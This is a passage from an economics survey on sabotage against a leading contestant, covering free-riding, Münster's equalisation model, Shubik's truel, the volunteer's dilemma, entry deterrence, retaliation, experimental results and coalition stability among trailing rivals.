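People may also contribute when, in theory, they have no reason to. Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, ran an experiment in which each group had one member with a high value for the prize and two with lower values. When a group's effort was the sum of its members' efforts, all three members, including the two with less to gain, spent significantly more than the theory predicted. They were helping their own group win and could not sabotage anyone,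 so this is only indirect evidence about how trailing rivals would behave.

### Sabotage within a group

Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, found a single payer in a model that includes sabotage. Two regions compete to host something like an airport, which would benefit some residents of the chosen region and harm others. Each resident can spend money to help their own region's bid or to undermine it. A region's strength is the total spent helping its bid minus the total spent undermining it, adjusted for how effective sabotage is.

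Only one resident in each region spends anything. Depending on the residents' stakes, the spenders are either those with the most to gain, in which case there is no sabotage, or those with the most to lose, in which case the regions in effect compete not to be chosen. For example, suppose the worst-affected resident in each of two regions would lose 100, nobody would gain more than 50, and a unit of sabotage cancels a unit of help. By Baik and Lee's formula, those two residents each spend 25 on sabotage and everyone else spends nothing, even a neighbour who would lose 99.

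The reason is the same as for rivals with strengths of 3 and 1. Costs are linear, so once the rival with the most at stake has spent as much as they want to, it isn't worthwhile for anyone else to spend more.

Baik and Lee's saboteurs undermine their own region's bid rather than a competitor's, and they free-ride on neighbours who also want it to lose. With only two regions, no third can gain from the damage. The model therefore supports the claim that the contestant with the most at stake makes the effort for everyone, but it does not support Konrad's claim that sabotage declines as the number of rivals grows.

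### Private benefits

A saboteur may also gain a reward that it does not have to share. For example, a firm that breaks into the leader's computers might find trade secrets to sell. If such rewards are worth 0.75 per unit of sabotage, the net cost of a unit falls from 1 to 0.25. Four equal rivals who care only about winning then carry out 8 units in total instead of 3. This is still less than would be best for them jointly, because the lower net cost also raises the joint optimum from 8 units to 18. If the private reward exceeded the cost, each rival would sabotage the leader whatever the others did.

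Olson and Zeckhauser explained some military spending in this way. Portugal had one of NATO's smallest economies but spent 7.7 per cent of its income on defence, the second-highest share in the alliance. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and the forces it raised to do so could also add to NATO's strength.

They concluded that distrust between allies need not weaken an alliance. Allies that suspect each other coordinate less well, but they keep larger forces in case they have to fight each other. Trailing rivals might behave similarly. If a rival built a spy network to disrupt the leader, it could later use the network against the other rivals, which would give it a reason to pay for the network rather than leave the expense to them.

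### Keeping out a new competitor

Economists have studied a related problem in markets where several established firms face a possible new entrant. If one firm spends money to keep the entrant out, the others benefit too. Gilbert and Vives (1986), in *Entry Deterrence and the Free Rider Problem*, found no underinvestment in deterrence, even though each firm might be expected to leave the expense to the others.

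In their model, the established firms sell identical goods and commit to production levels before the entrant decides whether to pay the fixed cost of entering. If their combined output is large enough, entry is not worthwhile. The price depends only on that combined output, and every unit costs the same to make, so a firm that produces a larger share of it earns more profit. Each firm therefore wants to produce as much of the output needed to deter entry as it can. In some cases the firms keep the entrant out even though they would all have earned more by producing less and letting it in.

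Deterrence is a public good in this model, but the firms deter the entrant with output that they also sell for their own profit. The extra output takes sales from the other established firms as well, so it resembles effort more than directed sabotage.

Waldman (1987), in *Noncooperative Entry Deterrence, Uncertainty, and the Free Rider Problem*, pointed out that earlier models had assumed firms know exactly how much investment will keep the entrant out. He found that uncertainty about the amount leads to underinvestment for some kinds of investment but not others.

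Uncertainty about how much spending it takes to deter an entrant can stop firms from contributing. Suppose two firms would each gain 60 if the entrant stayed out, and deterrence requires exactly 50 of total spending. If each pays 25, neither can save even 1 without letting the entrant in and losing 60, so both keep paying. Now suppose the required amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each 1 of spending then raises the chance of success by one percentage point, which is worth 0.6 to each firm. Neither pays, because 0.6 is less than the 1 spent, although both would gain if they shared the cost, since the combined benefit is 1.2.

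In Gilbert and Vives's model, firms do not free-ride even under uncertainty, because each still profits from selling the output that deters the entrant. *Free riding in noncooperative entry deterrence with differentiated products* showed that firms can free-ride without any uncertainty if their products are different enough. A firm that produces more then lowers the price of its own product more than it lowers the prices of the other firms' products, so it may prefer that another firm supply the extra output. The firms can therefore let the entrant in even when all of them would have earned more by keeping it out.

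## Why the leader is still the main target

Economists who study whom contestants sabotage usually find that the leader suffers most. This happens even though free-riding should protect the leader, since each rival hopes that another will carry out the sabotage. In some of their models, the strongest contestant is no more likely to win than anyone else, or even less likely.

### Shubik's three-way duel

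The economist Martin Shubik described an early version of this result in 1954. According to *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*, he used a truel, or three-person duel, to find out what sort of person is best suited to survive "when every man acts for himself and by himself".

Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* describes a nonlethal version of the game. Each player has a balloon and a pistol, and drops out when their balloon bursts. Before each shot, a random draw decides which remaining player may fire. The last player with a balloon wins.

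Suppose A hits the target 80 per cent of the time, B 60 per cent and C 40 per cent. A shoots at B, because A would rather face C in the final duel. B and C would both rather face each other than A, so both shoot at A. The chance that A scores the first hit is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4), or 44 per cent. Otherwise A is the first to drop out. If A hits B, A then beats C two-thirds of the time. A therefore wins only 29.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for B and 37 per cent for C. C does best because nobody shoots at C until A or B is out.

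Shubik saw a parallel in international relations, where a weak country can benefit from a conflict between two stronger ones.

Firing carries no penalty in this game, so C loses nothing by joining the attack on A. If the players instead fire in a fixed order, C does best to free-ride by shooting into the ground until A or B is out, because C then gets the first shot at the survivor. With the same accuracies, C wins 48 per cent of the time, A 33 per cent, and B, who has to fight A alone, 19 per cent.

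The strongest player can also have the best chance of surviving. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* analyses a version of the game that ends without a winner if all three players hold their fire in turn. When the two better shots move before the weakest, they can both hold their fire, which forces the weakest to shoot at someone. This favours the strongest player, but it is only one of several possible equilibria.

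### Münster's model

A single hit removes a player from a truel, but most sabotage only sets its victim back. Münster studied this kind of sabotage in a contest between three or more people who know each other's abilities, such as colleagues competing for a promotion. The contestants all choose at the same time how much effort to make and how much to sabotage each rival. As in the earlier promotion contest between two workers, output is effort minus sabotage suffered plus luck, and the highest output wins the only prize.

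A contestant has to beat every rival to win. Suppose a contestant has a 40 per cent chance of beating the leader and an 80 per cent chance of beating a weaker rival. If these chances are independent, the contestant has a 32 per cent chance of beating both. Sabotage that adds 5 percentage points to the chance of beating the leader raises this to 36 per cent, while adding 5 points to the chance of beating the weaker rival raises it only to 34 per cent. Sabotaging the leader helps more because the contestant will probably beat the weaker rival anyway.

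The same damage may add more points against one rival than against another. Münster assumes that luck follows a distribution for which this difference never makes the weaker rival the better target. Most distributions that economists commonly use meet this condition.

The raffle rule gives a similar result if sabotage removes a fixed share of the victim's strength. With strengths of 2, 1 and 1, a trailing rival raises its chance of winning by 8.3 percentage points if it halves the leader's strength, but by only 3.6 if it halves the other trailing rival's.

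Münster suggests that this could explain why some psychologists have found victims of workplace bullying to be unusually punctual, accurate and conscientious. Similarly, Chowdhury and Gürtler mention a study of satin bowerbirds in which bowers with an exaggerated number of berries suffered more destruction.

### How sabotage can equalise the chances

Münster makes two further assumptions. Output is linear in sabotage, so each unit destroys the same amount of output however much sabotage the victim has already suffered. The cost of sabotage depends only on a contestant's total, not on how the contestant divides it among rivals. Under these assumptions, all contestants have the same chance of winning in an interior equilibrium, where every contestant sabotages every rival at least a little.

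If contestant 1 were more likely to win than contestant 2, contestant 3 could move a unit of sabotage from 2 to 1 at no extra cost and improve its own chances. It would keep doing this until 1 and 2 were equally likely to win. The same argument applies to every pair of contestants. Münster also shows that the result holds even if not everyone sabotages everyone, as long as each contestant is sabotaged by at least two rivals.

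Unlike the players in Shubik's truel, these saboteurs do not push the strongest contestant below the others. If the leader fell behind, they would sabotage whoever was now ahead instead.

Münster gives an example in which costs rise with the square of effort and the square of total sabotage, and each weaker contestant's cost function is a fixed multiple of the leader's. The table shows the results for one leader and two equal rivals, scaled so that the leader's effort is always 12.

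| Rivals' costs relative to the leader's | Each rival's effort | Damage to the leader | Share of rivals' sabotage aimed at the leader | Everyone's output before luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 6 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 6.67 | 67% | 5.33 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 7.33 | 92% | 4.67 |
| 1.6 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 100% | 4.5 |

In the third row, the leader puts in 50% more effort than each rival but still has only a one-in-three chance of winning. The equilibrium determines how much damage each contestant suffers in total, but not exactly who inflicts it. Münster therefore calls the game a coordination game.

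### How much sabotage, and against whom

These results are compatible with free-riding, because free-riding affects how much sabotage the contestants commit, while Münster's argument is about how they divide it among their targets.

Both effects appear in Münster's example. Because of the dispersion effect, each contestant supplies half as much sabotage as effort in a field of three, and a ninth as much in a field of ten. Whatever the amount, the sabotage is aimed mainly at the leader.

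Free-riding gives a saboteur no reason to choose a victim other than the leader, because sabotaging anyone else also creates a public good. When a trailing rival of strength 1 halves the other trailing rival's strength, most of the benefit goes to the leader, who gains 7.1 points while the saboteur gains 3.6.

A leader can therefore be the main target and still suffer very little sabotage. In the earlier example with 25 trailing rivals, each would rather have sabotaged the leader than anyone else, but none was willing to carry out even the first unit.

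In Münster's example, by contrast, the first unit of sabotage costs almost nothing, so no rival stops completely. Nine rivals who each sabotage a little can then do as much damage to a single leader, relative to the leader's effort, as two who each sabotage more.

### Two other models

In *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, Chen (2003) also found that more able contestants suffer more attacks and that the most able may not have the best chance of promotion. Contestants in Chen's model differ in how well they work and how well they sabotage, and each further attack on the same victim does less damage than the one before. In Münster's model, one attack does not weaken the effect of another.

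Because of this difference, Chen's model does not have the equalising effect. The contestant with the highest expected output does not always suffer most. According to Münster, contestants in Chen's model attract attacks by being good at productive work relative to sabotage, rather than in absolute terms.

In Stergios Skaperdas and Bernard Grofman's model of election campaigns (*Modeling Negative Campaigning*, 1995), positive campaigning wins over undecided voters, while negative campaigning reduces an opponent's support but can also reduce the attacker's. When there are three candidates, none of them attacks the weaker of their two opponents, so any negative campaigning is either by or against the front-runner.

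### When the leader stays ahead

In Münster's model, the chances of winning become equal only if the rivals have enough sabotage to redirect toward the leader. In the last row of the table, where their costs are 1.6 times the leader's, they already aim all of it at the leader. If they were any weaker, they would have no more to redirect, and the leader would stay ahead despite being their only target.

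With a single leader, this limit rises from 1.6 in a field of three towards 2 as the field grows. With two equally strong contestants ahead of the rest, it falls from 2.5 in a field of three to about 1.6 in a field of ten. Münster concluded that full equalisation is less likely in large fields, but in this example that holds only when at least two contestants are strong.

Equalisation also fails if the leader is harder to damage than its rivals. In a version of the model where some contestants are "easy victims", those who are harder to sabotage are more likely to win. A leader with good defences can therefore keep an advantage even if everyone attacks it.

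*Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2009) shows how much the size of the lead matters. Three players compete over two rounds. In each round, a player can move one step forward for free and can also pay to push one rival back a step. The player furthest ahead at the end wins, and players tied for first have an equal chance of winning. The table shows what can happen in the final round.

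| Positions before the final round | Rivals who attack the leader | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Both | 0% |
| 2, 1, 0 | Both | 33% |
| 2, 0, 0 | Both | 50% |
| 3, 1, 0 | Neither | 100% |
| 3, 0, 0 | Neither | 100% |

A player one step ahead of two level rivals is certain to lose. A player three steps ahead is certain to win, because the rivals cannot close that gap and so don't try.

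Gürtler and Münster assume that sabotage costs less than an eighteenth of the value of the prize, so both rivals attack a leader who is one step ahead. If one rival attacks and the leader does nothing, all three players tie. If the second rival also attacks, the leader falls behind and the second rival's chance of winning rises from a third to a half. If an attack cost more than a sixth of the value of the prize, the second rival would do better to leave the attack to the first.

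When the leader is two steps ahead of two tied rivals, it is certain to win unless both attack it. An attack by only one rival is wasted, so there is also an equilibrium in which neither attacks. Gürtler and Münster point out that the rivals would abandon this equilibrium if they could agree to act together.

### When contestants attack someone else

An early attack may target the weakest player. Suppose two players in Gürtler and Münster's contest are level and the third is one step behind. If they are still in those positions in the final round, there is an equilibrium in which the two front-runners attack each other and the third player attacks one of them at random. The third player then wins half the time and each front-runner a quarter of the time. The front-runners can prevent this by pushing the third player out of reach in the first round. In the equilibrium Gürtler and Münster describe,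 the third player therefore suffers more sabotage in that round than either front-runner.

The leader may also be the only saboteur. In *Sabotaging Potential Rivals*, Amegashie and Runkel (2005) studied a knockout contest in which four players value the prize differently. Before the semi-finals, each can help the weaker player in the other semi-final to make a strong opponent less likely to reach the final. Their real-world example, taken from Chen, is Mario Cuomo, a former governor of New York. Many had regarded him as a top contender for the US presidency, and Chen suggested that he faded from the scene because too many people saw him as a potential rival.

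Suppose the strongest player meets the third-strongest in one semi-final, and the second-strongest meets the weakest in the other. If the gaps between neighbouring players' valuations are all equal, only the strongest player sabotages anyone. It spends an amount equal to a quarter of one gap on helping the weakest player, whose chance of reaching the final rises from almost nothing to 71 per cent. After subtracting this spending, the strongest player's expected payoff is about 46 per cent higher than without sabotage.

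The strongest player carries out the sabotage because it would gain most from an easier final. If the two strongest players meet in a semi-final instead, nobody sabotages anyone. Amegashie and Runkel explain that weakening someone in the other semi-final would then help the second-strongest player as much as the strongest. The sabotage would be a public good for the two of them, giving neither an advantage over the other.

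Klunover (2020), in *Nice guys don't always finish last*, also analysed a two-stage knockout with four players and found that, under certain conditions, players who refuse to sabotage are more likely to win than those who are willing to.

Extra prizes can also protect the leader. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) studies three-person contests in which the runner-up may also receive a prize. If the second prize is large enough, contestants shift their sabotage to weaker opponents, and the contest becomes better at selecting the most able person.

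The earlier example with chances of 40 and 80 per cent shows why. Suppose first and second place are worth the same, so the contestant only wants to avoid coming last. It comes last if it loses to both opponents, which happens 12 per cent of the time. Adding 5 points to its chance against the leader lowers this to 11 per cent, but adding 5 points to its chance against the weaker rival lowers it to 9 per cent. A contestant that would be content with second place therefore has more reason to attack whoever is behind it.

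Contests between teams are another exception. In Gürtler's model, from *A Note on Sabotage in Collective Tournaments*, contestants sabotage only the other team's weaker members, because this reduces that team's performance most.

### How the leader responds

A strong contestant that expects sabotage may decide not to compete. In the row of Münster's example where the rivals' costs are 1.5 times the leader's, the leader spends 1.5 times as much as each rival on effort and sabotage combined but has the same chance of winning, so it gains least from taking part. If the most able contestants have better alternatives, they may all stay out, and someone less able will then win the prize.

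Abler contestants can end up better off than the rest if extra effort quickly becomes very burdensome, because they then work only slightly harder and find the work easier. An organiser could also keep the ablest in the contest by paying everyone a fixed sum to take part. Even then, Münster warns, contestants would have less reason to improve their skills, because doing so would attract more sabotage.

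Other contestants may take part but hold back. When all three players in Gürtler and Münster's model start level, in one equilibrium none of them moves forward in the first round, even though moving is free, because anyone who did would be one step ahead in the final round and certain to lose. In another equilibrium everyone moves forward, but Gürtler and Münster find it less plausible because it requires players not to concentrate their attacks on whoever gets ahead.

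Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a later model by the same pair in which contestants also suffer psychologically from sabotage. Some help their opponents in the early rounds, or sabotage themselves, to avoid becoming targets later.

Ferguson found a similar incentive in a version of Shubik's truel in which the players choose their own accuracy, one after another. The first player chooses 50 per cent, although perfect accuracy is available. The second then chooses 100 per cent, and the third chooses just under 50 per cent. The second player wins a third of the time, while the third, who is the least accurate, has the best chance of winning, at five in twelve.

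A leader might instead hide its strength. Gürtler and Münster describe a model by Ishida in which able contestants conceal their ability early on to avoid sabotage. Münster also notes that people who do not work closely together are less likely to know who their strongest rival is, and so cannot aim their sabotage at that person.

Holding back makes sense only while rivals can still reach the leader. In Gürtler and Münster's contest, a player able to gain three steps before its rivals could respond would do better to take all three than to stop after one.

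## When one act of sabotage is enough

In most of the models so far, a rival can choose a little more or a little less sabotage, but sometimes a single act is enough. If a candidate leaks a recording that ends the front-runner's campaign, every other candidate benefits, and leaking it again would achieve nothing. Each candidate who has a copy may therefore withhold it and hope that somebody else takes the risk.

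### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) sets out the standard model of this situation. N parties decide at the same time whether to act. If at least one acts, all N receive a benefit B; otherwise, nobody receives anything. Anyone who acts incurs a cost C, which is smaller than B. Here the N parties are the trailing rivals, excluding the leader.

Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, Diekmann's game has no choice that is best whatever the others do. A rival should sabotage the leader if it expects no other rival to do so, and hold back if it expects at least one to.

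Suppose the rivals are identical and cannot agree on who should go. The natural prediction is a symmetric equilibrium, in which each holds back with the same probability q. A rival that acts gets B − C for certain. One that holds back gets B unless all N − 1 others hold back too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). Rivals leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same:

B − C = B(1 − q^(N−1))

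This gives q^(N−1) = C/B. The leader escapes if all N rivals hold back, so its chance of escaping is

q^N = (C/B)^(N/(N−1))

The table shows the results when acting costs a quarter of the benefit.

| Trailing rivals (N) | Chance that a given rival acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6.25% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 29.3% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 21.4% |
| 25 | 5.6% | 23.6% |

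In every row, each rival faces a 25 per cent chance that all the others will hold back, because that chance makes it indifferent between sabotaging and holding back. The leader escapes only if this rival holds back too. In a large group, any one rival almost certainly will, so the leader's chance of escaping approaches 25 per cent but never exceeds it.

If B is 100 and C is 25, each rival's expected payoff is 75, however many rivals there are. A rival would get the same payoff by acting itself, so the chance to free-ride gains it nothing on average. Part of the waste comes from several rivals acting at once. But *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom 2012) showed that larger groups still fail more often when only one of those who volunteer has to act and bear C.

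The table assumes that B stays the same as the group grows, which fits rivals who want to stop the leader. Rivals who care only about winning have to share the benefit. Suppose a successful act is worth 40 to all of them together, and a rival who acts gives up 5. With two equal rivals, each gains 20 and the leader escapes 6.25 per cent of the time. With four, each gains 10 and the leader escapes about 40 per cent of the time. With eight, each gains only 5, which just offsets the loss from acting, so none has a reason to act.

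### Who acts

The game also has N equilibria in which one particular rival always acts and the others never do. Nobody wants to change course, because the leader would escape if the rival who acts did not. The group does better in these equilibria, since the sabotage always happens and only one rival has to act. But Diekmann (1993) noted that parties usually cannot reach them without coordination.

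Differences between the rivals may help. If everyone knows that one rival has far more to gain, or a far lower cost of acting, the others may expect it to act and hold back. The equilibrium in which all the rivals randomise gives the opposite answer. Suppose B is 100 for each of two rivals, and acting costs the first 10 and the second 50. The first is indifferent between acting and holding back only if the second holds back 10 per cent of the time, and the second is indifferent only if the first holds back 50 per cent of the time. The rival with the higher cost therefore acts 90 per cent of the time, and the other only 50 per cent.

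People do not seem to behave like this. Healy and Pate ran an experiment with unequal costs in groups of two and six, and people volunteered less when the cost was higher (described in Kopányi-Peuker, 2018, *Yes, I'll do it*).

The order in which rivals decide can matter too. Konrad (2024), in *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes*, studied players who can neutralise raiders before the raiders attack. Raids are fewest when the least attractive target decides first and the most attractive decides last.

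### Waiting for someone else

Rivals can often wait and act only if nobody else has. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, analysed this waiting game for parties who value the public good equally but have different costs of providing it, with each party knowing only its own cost. Parties with higher costs wait longer, so the party with the lowest cost acts first. It still waits for a while, because it does not know that its cost is the lowest and someone else might act instead.

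Suppose, for example, that each rival's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full benefit, and that each discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. In equilibrium, a rival whose cost is half the benefit would wait about 3 years before acting in a group of two and 12 years in a group of five. Yet the first act tends to come sooner in a larger group, because somebody in it probably has a very low cost. The median delay is about eight months with two rivals, five months with five and five weeks with twenty-five.

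This depends on the possibility that someone can act at almost no cost. If all the rivals know that each rival's cost is a quarter of its benefit, the average delay in the symmetric equilibrium is 1.7 years with two rivals and 2.7 years with five, and it approaches 3.3 years as the group grows.

Private costs also change the results when rivals choose only once. In that case, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) found in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, the chance of success may rise or fall as the group grows, but average welfare always rises. A leader therefore cannot assume that having more rivals makes sabotage less likely.

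Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, objected that Bliss and Nalebuff had not really settled who would volunteer. If the parties can wait forever, then for each party there is an equilibrium in which that party volunteers immediately. Bilodeau and Slivinski found a single answer by assuming that time runs out and that everyone knows everyone else's costs and benefits.

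The same reasoning applies when the leader's advantage grows. Suppose stopping the leader is worth 100 to each rival now, but 10 less with each year that passes. Acting costs rival A 30 and rival B 60. B won't act after year 4, when the benefit falls below 60, and A won't act after year 7, when it falls below 30. Between years 4 and 7, A knows that B won't act, so A would act at once. Just before year 4, B would therefore rather wait for A than act itself. A can work this out, so it has no reason to wait then either. The same argument applies at every earlier date, so A acts at the start.

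In Bilodeau and Slivinski's model, the volunteer is the party that would stay willing to act the longest. Other things being equal, this is the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the least patience, or the longest time to enjoy the result. This holds regardless of whom the others would prefer to see act, as long as each would rather leave the job to anyone else than do it. A rival that expected to steal the leader's technology might not meet that condition, and might hurry to act first.

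If A and B were unsure of each other's costs, A might wait in the hope that B's were lower. Such delays can cost the rivals far more in total than the sabotage itself. With four rivals and the same falling benefit, a three-year delay costs each of them 30, or 120 in total, although the sabotage may cost the rival that acts only 30.

Delay also makes it less likely that anyone will act at all. A cost of 25 is a quarter of the benefit at the start but half of it after five years. If three identical rivals then had one chance to act, the leader would escape 35 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent at the start. But a rival that sees the benefit shrinking has a reason to act sooner.

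Competition between groups can also speed up action. *Preemption Contests Between Groups*, by Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg, models several groups in which the first person to take a costly action wins a prize for their group. Members of larger groups are more reluctant to act, but there is less delay when more groups compete. Two alliances that each wanted the spoils of the leader's fall might therefore act sooner than a single alliance of the same rivals.

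### When several must act

Some sabotage works only if enough parties take part. For example, a boycott may hurt the leader only if three of its five suppliers join. *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) models a group in which each person either makes a fixed contribution or does not, and the group gets the good only if enough people contribute.

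If exactly three of the five suppliers join, each of the three is decisive. Any of them that pulled out would save C but lose B, so all three stay in, the boycott succeeds, and the other two suppliers free-ride. If all five had to join, none could free-ride.

However, a supplier has no reason to boycott the leader if it expects nobody else to join. Nobody boycotting is therefore also an equilibrium, which it never is when one act is enough. The final round of Gürtler and Münster's contest had the same two equilibria when the leader was two steps ahead and only a joint attack could stop it.

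If the rivals cannot agree on who will contribute, each may again decide at random whether to do so. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) explains that a rival is then indifferent between contributing and not contributing when its chance of being decisive equals C/B. When two contributions are needed, a rival is decisive if exactly one of the others contributes. The table compares the leader's chances of escape when C/B is 0.25, using the symmetric equilibrium that is best for the rivals.

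| Trailing rivals | Leader escapes if one contribution is enough | Leader escapes if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 17.7% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 21.4% | 28.3% |

With three rivals, the leader is less safe when stopping it takes two of them rather than one. Each rival contributes 85 per cent of the time instead of 50, because the others are less likely to succeed without it. With ten rivals, each contributes about 23 per cent of the time instead of 14. That increase is too small to offset the need for a second contribution, so the higher threshold makes the leader safer.

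Nöldeke and Peña proved that, for any fixed threshold above one, the chance of success in this equilibrium falls as the group grows, and can drop to zero. If success takes six contributors and each gives up the equivalent of a fifth of the benefit, groups of up to 22 have some chance of success. In larger groups, the only symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

Rivals risk less if they get their contributions back when too few others join. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that for every randomised equilibrium without refunds, there is one with refunds that has more contributors on average. Suppliers could get much the same effect by pledging to join a boycott only if two others also did, but a rival that has already attacked the leader cannot get its contribution back.

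### Retaliation

If the leader retaliates, it can single out whoever attacked it. This raises C for the saboteur but does not reduce the benefit to the others, so each rival has a stronger reason to leave the attack to someone else.

Suppose each of three rivals gains 100 if any of them sabotages the leader, but whoever does so loses 25. If the leader is sure to inflict a further loss of 50 on any saboteur, the total loss is 75, and the leader's chance of escaping sabotage rises from 12.5 to 65 per cent. If the leader has only a 50 per cent chance of identifying the saboteur, the expected total loss is 50 and the chance of escape is 35 per cent.

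The leader would gain less by inflicting the same loss on all three rivals whenever any of them acted, because holding back would no longer protect a rival from punishment if another one acted. The benefit of an act would fall to 50 for everyone while its private cost stayed at 25, so the leader would escape sabotage only 35 per cent of the time, even if it could always identify the saboteur.

A threat to take just over 75 from any saboteur would protect the leader completely if the rivals believed it. The sabotage would still be worth 300 to the three rivals together, but none of them would give up more than 100 for it.

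Rivals can weaken such a threat if acting together reduces the burden on each of them. Weesie and Franzen analysed a version in which the volunteers share the burden equally. Each party is then more likely to volunteer, although larger groups still supply too little of the public good.

Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, assume that each volunteer's cost falls much faster as more people act. If a lone volunteer would bear a cost equal to a quarter of the benefit, two would bear a sixteenth each and three a sixty-fourth each. By their formula, the chance that nobody acts stays below 1 per cent in groups of any size. They give the example of whistleblowers, whose employer finds it harder to retaliate as more of them come forward. Saboteurs would lose this advantage if the leader could punish each of three attackers as severely as a lone one.

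### What people do in experiments

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play the game 20 times for money in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Everyone in a group received 1 if somebody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did. Volunteering cost 0.2, a quarter of the 0.8 gain, as in the first table.

As predicted, people volunteered less often in larger groups. But larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, whereas the theory predicts the opposite. The next table compares the equilibrium with fitted volunteering rates, not raw averages, from *Application*, a chapter that re-estimates Goeree and colleagues' statistical model from their data. The last column is calculated from these rates.

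| Group size | Predicted volunteering | Fitted volunteering | Predicted chance of no volunteer | Chance implied by fitted rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6.25% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 18.9% | 10.9% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21.0% | 8.9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22.0% | 7.2% |

Goeree and colleagues explained the pattern by assuming that people tend to choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the two options are worth nearly the same. Mistakes pull the volunteering rate towards 50 per cent. People therefore volunteer slightly less than predicted in a group of two but more than predicted in a group of twelve, which makes the larger group more likely than predicted to get the one volunteer it needs.

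*Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) offers another explanation, based on some people's dislike of unknown odds. In that model, large groups contain some people who always volunteer and others who never do, and the public good is certain to be provided.

Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups, with 648 people each making a single decision in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was 10 euros per person, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8 euros. At the lower cost, 31 per cent volunteered in groups of three and 21 per cent in the group of about 100, for which the theory predicts less than 1 per cent. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. In the largest low-cost group, about 22 people each paid 5 euros to volunteer when one volunteer was enough.

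The theory did better in groups of three. It predicts a volunteer in 65 per cent of these groups at the lower cost and 28 per cent at the higher cost. The actual figures were 67 and 41 per cent. A leader with only two or three serious rivals may therefore benefit from their hesitation about as much as the theory predicts, especially if acting is expensive. With many rivals, the experiments suggest that somebody will probably act. That is less certain for sabotage, because these volunteers risked a few euros to help a group and had no retaliation to fear.

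Some people want to be the one who acts. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave everyone in a group 10 dollars except one member. The others had 30 seconds to offer to give up a small sum so that this member would receive almost as much as they had. Only the first to volunteer had to pay. When helping cost 1 dollar and was anonymous, 22 per cent volunteered at the first possible instant. At a cost of 4 dollars, 15 per cent did, and the share who refused even when nobody else could help rose from 21 to 40 per cent.

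If 15 per cent of potential volunteers are this eager, a group of three has a 39 per cent chance of including at least one, and a group of twenty has a 96 per cent chance. Publicly naming the donors raised the eager share from 22 to 36 per cent when helping cost 1 dollar. But publicly naming saboteurs would probably discourage them, because the leader would know whom to punish.

Even when people can see that nobody has acted yet, they often wait until the end. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit them all. About 84 per cent of the groups succeeded, and in roughly two-thirds of those cases the investment came at the last moment. Waiting did not reduce the benefit in this experiment, though it would for rivals of a leader who was pulling away.

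## Whether trailing rivals can form a coalition

Rivals who buy too little sabotage, or who wait for someone else to act, could agree on how much to buy and share the cost. In the worked example, four equal trailing rivals compete for a prize worth 100 against a leader as strong as all of them together. Acting separately, they buy 3 units of sabotage, and each has a payoff of 19.25 if they share the cost equally. If they agreed to buy 8 units, the joint optimum, each would get 20.5.

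Agreements may also include only some of the rivals. Suppose a coalition chooses the amount of sabotage that is best for its members combined and divides the cost equally among them. With m members, it buys until

25m/(2 + X)² = 1

which gives X = 5√m − 2. An outsider still considers only its own benefit and would stop at 3 units. Every coalition buys more than that, so outsiders pay nothing.

| Members | Sabotage bought (X) | Leader's chance | Each member's payoff | Each outsider's payoff | Payoff from leaving if the others stay together |
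|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 20% | – | 19.25 | – |
| 2 | 5.07 | 14.1% | 18.93 | 21.46 | 19.25 |
| 3 | 6.66 | 11.5% | 19.89 | 22.11 | 21.46 |
| 4 | 8 | 10% | 20.5 | – | 22.11 |

Two rivals who form a coalition end up worse off than if they had not. Their extra sabotage is worth 1.46 to every rival, but it raises each member's cost of sabotage by 1.79, partly because the two rivals outside the coalition stop contributing to the sabotage.

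Larger coalitions benefit their members, but a member of any coalition would gain by leaving if the others stayed together. By this test, no coalition is stable unless somebody can enforce the agreement.

Rivals that strongly want to stop the leader can still gain by leaving a coalition. If the four rivals cared only about stopping the leader, with a stake of 100 each, a coalition of all four would make each 2.5 better off than acting separately. But a member that left would gain another 3.7.

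### What the others do when a member leaves

In *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, a survey of the theory, Bloch (2010) distinguishes two assumptions about what happens when a member leaves a coalition. Either the remaining members stay together, as in the table, or the coalition dissolves. If it dissolves, the member that leaves gets 19.25, so coalitions of three and four can hold, but a coalition of two still fails.

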